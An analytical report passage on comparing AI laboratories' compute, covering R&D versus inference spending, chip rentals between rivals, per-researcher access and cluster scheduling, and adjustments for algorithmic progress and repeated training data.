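The division of compute between research and customers reversed the order of Lab A and Lab B, and it can also change the ranking of real laboratories. Companies rarely publish chip-hours by purpose, so most of the evidence is in dollars. The table combines the 2024 figures that Epoch AI compiled for OpenAI, Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the reported 2025 figures for OpenAI.

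| | Period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from stock-market filings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from press reports of internal documents and need more caution. OpenAI's 2024 accounts listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only part of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute. Three years would imply $3 billion and an R&D share of 77%.

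Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold. If research's share of compute at the end of each year matched its share for that year as a whole, research compute grew only about 3.1-fold, from 282,000 to 870,000 H100e, because customers took a larger share. Using total compute to measure research growth would therefore overstate the growth factor by almost half.

The split also narrows OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. At a 60% research share, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100e for research, so OpenAI's lead falls from 46% to 21%. The chance that OpenAI was ahead falls from 92% to about 76%, even before allowing for errors in the shares. Anthropic would draw level if its research share were 73%. That is plausible, since *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion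 compute bill in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI may have had the largest fleet while DeepMind used the most compute for research, but the evidence is too weak to settle it. Alphabet was spending perhaps $15–20 billion a year on AI research at the end of 2025, including salaries. OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion R&D budget on compute. If DeepMind spent the same fraction on compute and its chips cost $1.00 per H100e-hour, it had between 720,000 and 960,000 H100e for research, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. SemiAnalysis' 40% figure would put DeepMind far ahead, at 1.37 million.

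OpenAI spent $5.0 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs, probably most of it for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours, which would cost about $390 million at $2.12 per chip-hour.

A single training run can occupy a large share of a laboratory's chips while it lasts. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 H100s in the middle of 2024, so GPT-4.5 would have occupied about a third of its chips for four months, although it took only 8% of the year's R&D compute budget.

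A company that follows the leaders may also need fewer experiments because, as Denain and Wu point out, it can learn from publications and rumours, or train on the output of a leading model. A hypothetical leader with 900,000 H100e for research would use 90,000 for its released models if it devoted 10% to final runs, while a follower with 600,000 would use 138,000 if it devoted 23%. The 10% and 23% shares are close to those estimated for OpenAI and MiniMax. Comparing final runs alone would make the follower look like the larger laboratory.

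The evidence for this pattern is weak. Z.ai is also a follower, and its share of 12% is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model, MiniMax's share is also about 12%.

### Partners' clouds and rented chips

Epoch AI's totals include the chips that run Anthropic's models on partners' clouds, but not those that run OpenAI's. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales, which suggests that those sales were roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. Since research took most of Anthropic's compute, the chips behind those sales were, by this estimate, only about 10% of its total. The chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have equalled up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet.

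Excluding these chips for both companies reduces Anthropic's total to about 1.07 million H100e and raises OpenAI's lead from 46% to 63%. Including them for both, at the 25% figure, raises OpenAI's total to 2.18 million and its lead to 83%. The published comparison, which counts them only for Anthropic, is therefore the most favourable of the three to Anthropic.

The comparison with DeepMind has a similar problem. DeepMind's total of 1.58 million H100e includes about 600,000 in Google's cloud business, much of which runs Gemini for other companies. OpenAI's total omits the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for some of OpenAI's business customers. Adding 25% to OpenAI's total to account for these chips would raise its chance of exceeding DeepMind's from about 60% to 83%. That addition makes sense only for comparing commercial reach, and even there the case for it has weakened, because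 OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from these customers since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026.

Rivals now also rent chips to each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If the Colossus 1 chips had changed hands in December 2025, Anthropic would have had 1.47 million H100e and SpaceXAI 355,000. Anthropic's total would have risen from 1.9 times SpaceXAI's to 4.1 times, even though neither company bought any chips. Google rents chips to Anthropic and agreed to rent others from SpaceX starting in October. An analyst who adds owners' totals to tenants' totals will count the rented chips twice.

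Some of this capacity could change hands again quickly. The 90-day notice period in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison, applies only after an initial term. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic's first SpaceX agreement could end by early April 2027 and its second by the end of May. It expects Anthropic to give up these chips before any others, because they cost the most and are the easiest to return.

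### After December 2025

The five-laboratory table is a year old. Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but it puts SpaceX's fleet in mid-2026 at about 1.4 million H100e, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. The Google deal would take another 280,000 from that unless SpaceX added chips first. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 bill. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If those forecasts are right, OpenAI has lost most of its lead in power, and the 92% figure is out of date.

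Anthropic's accounts show its rapid growth but make its compute capacity look larger than it is. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which attributes $5.0 billion of that expense to short-term commitments and describes them as significantly more expensive than comparable multi-year ones.

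Dividing the whole bill by $1.30 per H100e-hour, a typical price for a three-year rental in 2025, gives an average of 3.4 million H100e over the quarter. If the short-term chips instead cost $4.50 per H100e-hour, the price implied by Google's deal with SpaceX, the $5.0 billion pays for only 500,000 H100e and the remaining $4.86 billion for 1.7 million, or 2.2 million in total. Using $1.30 for the whole bill would then overstate Anthropic's capacity by more than half. Both prices are assumptions, and the expense may include more than chip rental, so even 2.2 million is only a rough guide.

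*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term chips with cheaper long-term capacity. Its compute could then keep growing while its bill grows slowly or falls. Signed contracts are also a poor guide to present capacity. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but it expects to pay only $69.8 billion of that in the twelve months after September 2026. About $214 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier securing financing, or falls under contracts that a party can terminate.

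### Checking a published comparison

A headline could truthfully say that Google had nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and readers would learn almost nothing about the two laboratories. Before relying on a comparison like this:

- Check that every figure refers to running chips that the laboratory can use. Owned, ordered and announced chips each need a separate comparison.
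- Compare the dates. When fleets grow fourfold a year, a figure that is three months newer makes a laboratory look 41% larger.
- For a laboratory inside a bigger company, find out who supplied its share of the parent's chips. If the share is a guess, recalculate with one-third and two-thirds and see whether the order changes.
- Look at how the author treats models on partners' clouds. A lead of less than 25% could come entirely from counting them for one developer and not for another.
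- Search for large rentals between the companies, and make sure that only the tenant's total includes those chips.
- If the claim is about research, ask for the R&D share and whether it measures dollars or chip time. Experiments, final runs and customer service can use chips at different prices and different utilisation.
- Confirm that the author converted every chip to the same unit, and that the unit suits the work.
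- Turn the intervals into a probability. With estimates as uncertain as those for OpenAI and DeepMind, one median has to be about 1.5 times the other before there is a 90% chance that the order is right.

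## Measuring what individual researchers can use

The researchers at a laboratory or university share its compute, and seldom equally. Someone planning an experiment needs to know how many chips they can get, how soon and for how long, which they cannot work out from the organisation's total. Five measures cover most of it:

- Chip-hours per researcher per month.
- The largest single job allowed, in chips and in days.
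- Waiting time between submitting a job and its start.
- The share of requested chip-hours that the researcher actually gets.
- The cloud budget, meaning money the researcher can spend on rented chips.

Chip-hours alone can mislead because they don't show how many chips a researcher can use at once. A researcher with 2,880 chip-hours a month might have four chips for all 30 days or 288 chips for ten hours. A student running many small experiments would prefer the four chips, while someone testing whether a training method still works at scale would need the 288. Waiting for chips also reduces how much compute a researcher can use. If they may use four chips for three days at a time but wait two days before each run, they complete six runs in 30 days and get 1,728 chip-hours instead of 2,880.

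### Academic researchers

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about what they could use for an individual project. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Of the respondents, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers, which usually limits a job to eight chips. One respondent reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

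The sample is small and self-selected. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. They count the 66% who rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower as dissatisfied, though some who chose the middle score may be fairly content.

A researcher with no cloud budget may still have substantial compute if their university owns servers. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. Over those five years, the purchased server costs at most 57 cents per chip-hour before electricity and staff, while the reserved one costs $1.86. Without a cloud budget, however, the researcher lacks the flexibility to rent 64 chips for the week before a deadline.

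Newer studies give similar figures. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The survey also found a median of four people per project, so four GPUs may mean only one per person.

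Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. They took the largest set of GPUs each paper reported and multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak 16-bit speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s or about 1.3 H100s.

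Papers are an imperfect record of access to compute. Only 38.5% of those Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported, and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments that they left out of the final paper. Projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips are missing. A chip count also leaves out time, so a paper that took four GPUs for a weekend looks the same as one that took them for six months.

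### What four H100s can train in a month

Suppose a researcher has four H100s for 30 days and achieves 40% utilisation. At 16 bits, the chips can do:

4 × 989 trillion × 2.59 million seconds × 0.40 ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. With 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, N is about 5.8 billion, and the model trains on about 117 billion tokens.

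Khandelwal and colleagues used a benchmark to estimate that four H100s would take 69 days to repeat the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model trained on about 300 billion tokens. At that speed, training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 32 days. That speed implies a utilisation of about 53%, higher than the assumed 40%, but the benchmark extrapolates from the timing of a few training steps, so it doesn't include time lost to crashes.

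The benchmark also depends on good settings. Across the Pythia models, the best combination of settings was on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults. Losing that speedup would roughly halve the size of the model a researcher could train in the month, to about 2.8 billion parameters, because the compute needed grows with the square of the model's size.

Few of the academics in the 2024 survey had four H100s for a month, since only 10% had access to any H100s. With four A100s for a week, also at 40% utilisation, a researcher gets about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Using the whole allocation for one run also leaves no compute for experiments. If the researcher with four H100s used only 10% of the month's compute for the final run, close to the share OpenAI uses for final runs, the model would have about 1.8 billion parameters.

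### Campus and national machines

Many academics share larger machines. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, researchers receive credits or hours on university and regional clusters and then submit jobs to a queue, often with significant delays. A researcher with a generous allocation of hours can therefore still face long waits. Some researchers also get access to company clusters through internships and joint projects. Others pay to use commercial models but can't inspect or change them, which rules out some kinds of research.

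Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that researchers at R1 universities, the official category for the most research-intensive universities in the United States, made up about 71% of users of national machines from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The average R1 user therefore got only about 1.2 times as much time as the average user elsewhere. R1 universities have a large share of the time mostly because they have most of the users.

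Whether that is unfair depends on where the potential users work. R1 universities' share is roughly proportional if they employ about 70% of the researchers who need such machines, but if they employ only 40%, many researchers elsewhere are missing out. The figures also include fields other than AI, and they end in 2023, before public programmes for AI researchers had grown much.

Data on where machines are located can be even harder to interpret. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) finds that four institutions hosted about 74% of the country's institutional GPU capacity in 2024. Some GPUs in the Australian clusters are open to general users, but others belong to particular research groups, so a researcher at one of these four institutions may still have little access.

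### Ai2 and the jobs that did nothing

Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory in Seattle, has more chips per person than most universities. Its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, describes thousands of H100s, B200s and B300s shared by about 150 researchers, or at least 13 chips each. Even so, at any moment the researchers have outstanding requests for two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

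Ai2 used to run jobs in order of priority. Each team could also protect jobs on a limited number of GPUs from preemption (being stopped to make room for other jobs). Teams could exceed that limit with unprotected jobs when GPUs were idle.

Researchers found ways around these rules. Some ran jobs that did nothing, to keep a machine ready, because they could not start debugging jobs quickly enough when something went wrong. Eventually only high-priority jobs got any GPU time. When a machine needed maintenance, Ai2's engineers had to negotiate with the owners of any protected jobs on it, which took most of the time they spent on support requests.

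Ai2 first tried to control priorities more tightly, then gave important projects sole use of particular GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited.

Ai2's new system gives teams a share of GPU time instead of particular GPUs. Managers divide the time in advance among their projects and researchers, based on expected impact, and the scheduler uses these shares to choose between waiting jobs. Suppose a project receives 10% of a 1,000-GPU cluster, or 72,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. It could use 100 GPUs all month, or use 300 for ten days and leave them to other teams for the other twenty. Managers now argue about budgets before the work begins, instead of about each job as it arrives.

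For this to work, the scheduler has to keep a record of past use so that it can favour a team that has been waiting. Without that record, according to NVIDIA, one team can run job after job while another with the same priority and entitlement waits indefinitely.

At Runway, which makes video-generation models, each team has a reserved quota of GPUs. Other teams can borrow any that are idle, but the team that holds the quota can take them back by stopping the borrowers' jobs. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) reports that GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Under such a system, a researcher's guaranteed and borrowed GPUs need to be counted separately, because a long run on borrowed GPUs can be stopped at any time.

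### Estimating demand from a queue

A queue at one moment is a poor measure of how much work people want to do over a month, so Ai2's backlog does not show that the laboratory needs two or three times as many GPUs.

If a cluster has 1,000 GPUs and every job runs for one day, it can just keep up with researchers who submit jobs needing 1,000 GPUs each day. If an old backlog makes each job wait a day and a half, jobs needing 1,500 GPUs are waiting at any moment while 1,000 GPUs are busy. Running and waiting jobs together then need 2.5 times as many GPUs as the cluster has, although every job eventually runs. Another 1,500 GPUs would clear the backlog within a day and then sit idle unless researchers began submitting more work.

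A cluster that is far too small could produce the same snapshot. Suppose researchers submit jobs needing 2,500 GPUs each day, jobs needing 1,000 GPUs start at once, and researchers cancel the rest after a day. Jobs needing 1,500 GPUs are still waiting while 1,000 GPUs are busy, but researchers get only 40% of what they ask for. To tell these cases apart, an organisation has to record the chip-hours that researchers request, complete and cancel over several weeks. Ai2 describes two or three workloads competing for every GPU-hour, which sounds more like the overloaded cluster, but the backlog alone isn't enough to tell.

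Parked jobs make the queue harder to interpret. If they hold 100 of the 1,000 GPUs, occupancy is still 100%, and the queue grows because only 900 GPUs are doing any work. The researchers who park jobs mainly want a few GPUs at short notice, so a small reserve for debugging might be enough, even though the occupancy and queue figures suggest a need for more chips. Recording waiting times separately for short and long jobs would reveal the need for short-notice access.

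Priority labels stopped being useful at Ai2 because researchers gave up nothing by marking a job as urgent. Under a time budget, hours spent on one job are no longer available for another, so researchers have a reason to save them for work they value. Rewarding high utilisation can encourage users to waste compute. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who promised to keep them busy, which led some users to add infinite loops to their programs.

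A queue can also understate demand. A researcher who expects to wait three days may never submit the job, and one who knows that a 500-GPU request will fail may not plan the experiment. To find this demand, a laboratory has to ask researchers what they would run with more chips.

### Inside frontier laboratories

Researchers at the largest companies compete for chips too. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reported that executives were having to intervene personally in the scramble for compute, amid fights over how to get more and which projects should come first. Like Ai2's queue, these fights are good evidence that staff want more chips than they can have, but not of how many more they could use well.

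A researcher's access to chips can also change when the total number does not. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computer systems, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of these GPUs, and that the total fell by only about 2%, even though researchers whose experiments needed Astra had far fewer.

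OpenAI's researchers also use compute through AI agents, which write code and monitor training runs. OpenAI values this use at the list prices it charges outside customers for its API. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 a day. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day, four times as much. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes growth that would produce a fourfold rise in about two months. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, finds that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which means doubling at least every five or six weeks. Because agent use is growing this fast, a figure for it is of little value without a date.

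The $2,400 is a list price, not what OpenAI spends on chips for each researcher. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, the price implied by OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill, $2,400 would rent about 62 H100e for 24 hours. If computing makes up only a quarter of the list price, the agents need about 16 H100e. Both estimates cover only inference and exclude the chips researchers use to train experimental models. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the typical scientist may use more or less than the median.

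Researchers who depend on another company's models can lose access when that company runs short of capacity. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted and limited Meta's use of Gemini. Meta then told staff to use tokens more efficiently. Meta owned more than 2 million H100e at the time, but it could not run Gemini on them without Google's permission.

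### Reporting the spread

The average compute per researcher can be far from what most researchers can use. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 people reported access to about 11,200 GPUs, an average of 49 each, but 62% of respondents had fewer than eight. Fifteen people reported access to 86% of the total, and without them the average falls to about 7.5. The total may also count some GPUs more than once, since colleagues who share a cluster could each have reported all of it.

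OpenAI's agent use is similarly uneven. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, about 12 times the median. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. If use in August followed a lognormal distribution, the mean was about $3,800 a day and the top tenth of researchers accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total. In that case, OpenAI could have reported the typical researcher's daily use as either $600 (the median) or $3,800 (the mean).

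| | Median | Mean | Held by the largest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per person, 2023 survey | under 8 | 49 | top 6.6% of people: 86% |
| GPUs per paper, Hao and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 4 | 46 | |
| Peak speed per paper, Chen and colleagues, 2020–2023 | | | top 20% of papers: 84–90% |
| Agent use per day, OpenAI, August 2026 | over $600 | about $3,800 (estimate) | top 10% of researchers: about 74% (estimate) |

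The share held by the largest users, which Chen and colleagues calculate for each year, usefully supplements the median. A laboratory could report the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of chip-hours per researcher, along with the share used by the top tenth. It should report the same percentiles for waiting times, and list the largest job each group of staff may run. Separate figures for each group would be useful because students, new employees and safety researchers may have much less access than the median researcher, even when the laboratory's total is growing.

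The figures should include researchers who used no chips, since leaving them out makes access look wider than it is. Some of these researchers may be theorists who did not ask for any, so the figures should also report the share of requests granted alongside chip-hours. The length of the reporting period also affects how equal access appears. If ten researchers take turns using a whole cluster for a month each, every monthly report will show one person with all the compute, but a report covering all ten months will show equal shares.

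## Adjusting for algorithms and data

Two laboratories with the same usable compute can train very different models if one has better methods or better data. Forecasters allow for this by calculating effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the physical compute, and A is the compute-equivalent gain, meaning that a reference method would need A times as much compute to reach the same result. A can vary with the reference method, the result or the size of the run.

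### Estimating A

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They included the year in the formula so that a newer model could perform as if it had more parameters and data than it did. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the gain in effective compute is the gain in effective parameters multiplied by the gain in effective data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval of about 5 to 14 months), or a 2.8-fold improvement a year.

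This approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Ho has since called that assumption "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), and accepts that the true rate could be much slower or faster.

A simpler approach is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute that any model has used to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this with estimates of training compute and an index of benchmark scores. The results are noisy because there are few models at each level. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over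 a year.

This approach can also overstate followers' efficiency. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, and analysts usually leave out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That looks like an A of more than 30, but the saving depended on somebody having trained BERT first.

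The experimental approach is to change one part of a model at a time and measure the compute it needs to reach the same error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports such tests on small transformers, the design behind most current language models. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but a model with all the changes gained only a factor of 7.9. Multiplying published gains for individual innovations will therefore probably overestimate A.

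### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A 7.9-fold gain is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' method implies for 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the difference to scale. In its experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending those trends to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and adding the other innovations gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. That run size fits the 2023 trend for notable models, though the largest runs that year used far more compute. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data account for 88% of the gain at the larger size, measured on a logarithmic scale.

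The larger figure is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is more than 100,000 times as large as any of them. But if the pattern holds even roughly, a small laboratory gains much less than a large one from the same published methods.

It also means that effective compute can exaggerate the gap between two laboratories. If A grew steadily between those two sizes of run, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose two laboratories use identical modern methods and one has ten times as much compute. The larger laboratory then has about 23 times as much effective compute when measured against an LSTM, but ten times as much when measured against a modern transformer. A comparison of current laboratories should therefore use a current method as the reference.

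Measured progress also depends on the choice of reference algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large models that all use the same improved transformer. Their A grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that analysts could mistake the growing advantage of one old innovation for a steady flow of new ones.

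### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's best guess is that A grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The estimate covers all training, including the later stages in which models learn to reason. The central figure is hard to reconcile with actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better data and efficiency gains that grow with scale could explain some of that improvement, but Ho is not sure they explain enough.

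Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of methods and data separately by training combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and comparing scores on fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, far less than the 44 expected from multiplying the two gains.

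This supports the argument in Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), at least for small models. Large models may depend less on carefully selected text, and Patel and Han point out that many design changes were valuable because they made large runs possible. Their experiment also leaves out synthetic data and anything laboratories keep private, so 1.57 is probably too low for a leading laboratory.

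A has a separate value for running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that the efficiency of running them improves about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines that work with three estimates based on training and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. A laboratory can run its models efficiently and still need a lot of compute to train them.

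A also depends on the task. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that effective compute for image classification doubled about every nine months, with an interval of 3.6 to 25 months. In Patel and Han's tests, a collection containing code, scientific papers and legal opinions did worse than one made only of web pages, probably because most of the benchmark questions were in ordinary English. Programming tests might have shown the opposite.

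### Two laboratories with the same chips

Suppose Lab X and Lab Y each have 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, but Lab Y's methods and data are six months ahead. If A grows by a factor of g each year, Lab Y's A is √g times Lab X's. The most commonly quoted range for g is 3 to 60, as in *The Closing Window* (2026). The experiments suggest lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

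| Source of the rate | Growth in A per year | Lab Y's effective compute relative to Lab X's, same chips | The same, if Lab X has twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| MIRI | 60 | 7.7 | 3.9 |

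If the two laboratories have equal chips, Lab Y leads in effective compute at every published rate of algorithmic progress, but its lead ranges from 25% to nearly eightfold. If Lab X has twice the compute, either laboratory could be ahead, depending on which published rate is used, and they tie at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year. Lab Y's six-month algorithmic lead is also uncertain. If it were only three months, the tie would come at a rate of sixteenfold a year.

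The rates at the two ends of the table are the least suitable for comparing leading laboratories. MIRI's measures how quickly cheaper models reach a level another model has already reached, and Patel and Han's covers only small runs with public methods. Rates of 2 to 10 would put Lab Y's lead at a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. That range is still much wider than the uncertainty in most chip estimates, so it is better to publish C on its own and give A as a separate range.

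### How parameters trade against data

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasts and the work of Ho and colleagues both start from a scaling law in which a model's error falls as its parameters or training tokens increase. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model or use more training tokens, but not both. The law's two exponents are about equal, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. For example, a laboratory with four times the compute should double both.

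DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed how much the balance between model size and training data matters. With 70 billion parameters, it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar compute budget because DeepMind trained it on four times as much data.

Data has kept up with compute so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and datasets 2.5-fold, slightly more than the 2.2-fold needed to split compute growth evenly between model size and data. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by only 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold. At those rates, a laboratory that uses all its text once today would want eight times as many tokens in three years but have 9% more, so it would have to go through its text about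 seven times.

### Expressing a data shortage as lost compute

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what such repetition costs. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, and that further passes lost value quickly after about sixteen. If a laboratory has U unique tokens and goes through them n times, their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh data is:

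D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15))]

Training on a dataset for four passes is equivalent to training for one pass on fresh data 3.72 times the dataset's size. For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the share of compute lost is 1 − 3.72/4, or 7%. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times the dataset's size in fresh data, a loss of 34%. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times the dataset's size.

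*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) replaces the 15 with a number that falls as the model grows and as the amount of unique data per parameter increases. The table applies both formulas to runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, including repeated tokens.

| Passes over the data | Muennighoff and colleagues, any size | Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | Qin and colleagues, 100 billion parameters |
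|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% lost | 4% lost | 24% lost |
| 4 | 7% | 14% | 54% |
| 8 | 18% | 25% | 73% |
| 16 | 34% | 39% | 84% |

The last column is not very reliable, because the largest model Qin and colleagues trained had only 600 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters, and after four passes over its training data, its error was only 0.5% higher than with fresh data. Qin's formula predicts an increase of about 2% for that run, though the two groups used different text.

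*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each run on repeated data directly with runs on fresh data. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. In four-pass runs with a billion unique tokens, the repeated part was worth 81% as much as fresh text for the smallest model and 59% for a one-billion-parameter model, a loss of 14% to 31% of the run's compute. Four passes may therefore lose much more compute than the 7% in the older formula, though two seem to lose little.

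Chai and Xiong also found that extra compute can make a model worse. With half a billion unique tokens, they predict the lowest error at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a billion tokens, the best run takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doubling the data almost quadruples the compute that the laboratory can use productively, and any compute beyond that point is wasted. Muennighoff's formula can't show this harm, because in it another pass never raises the error.

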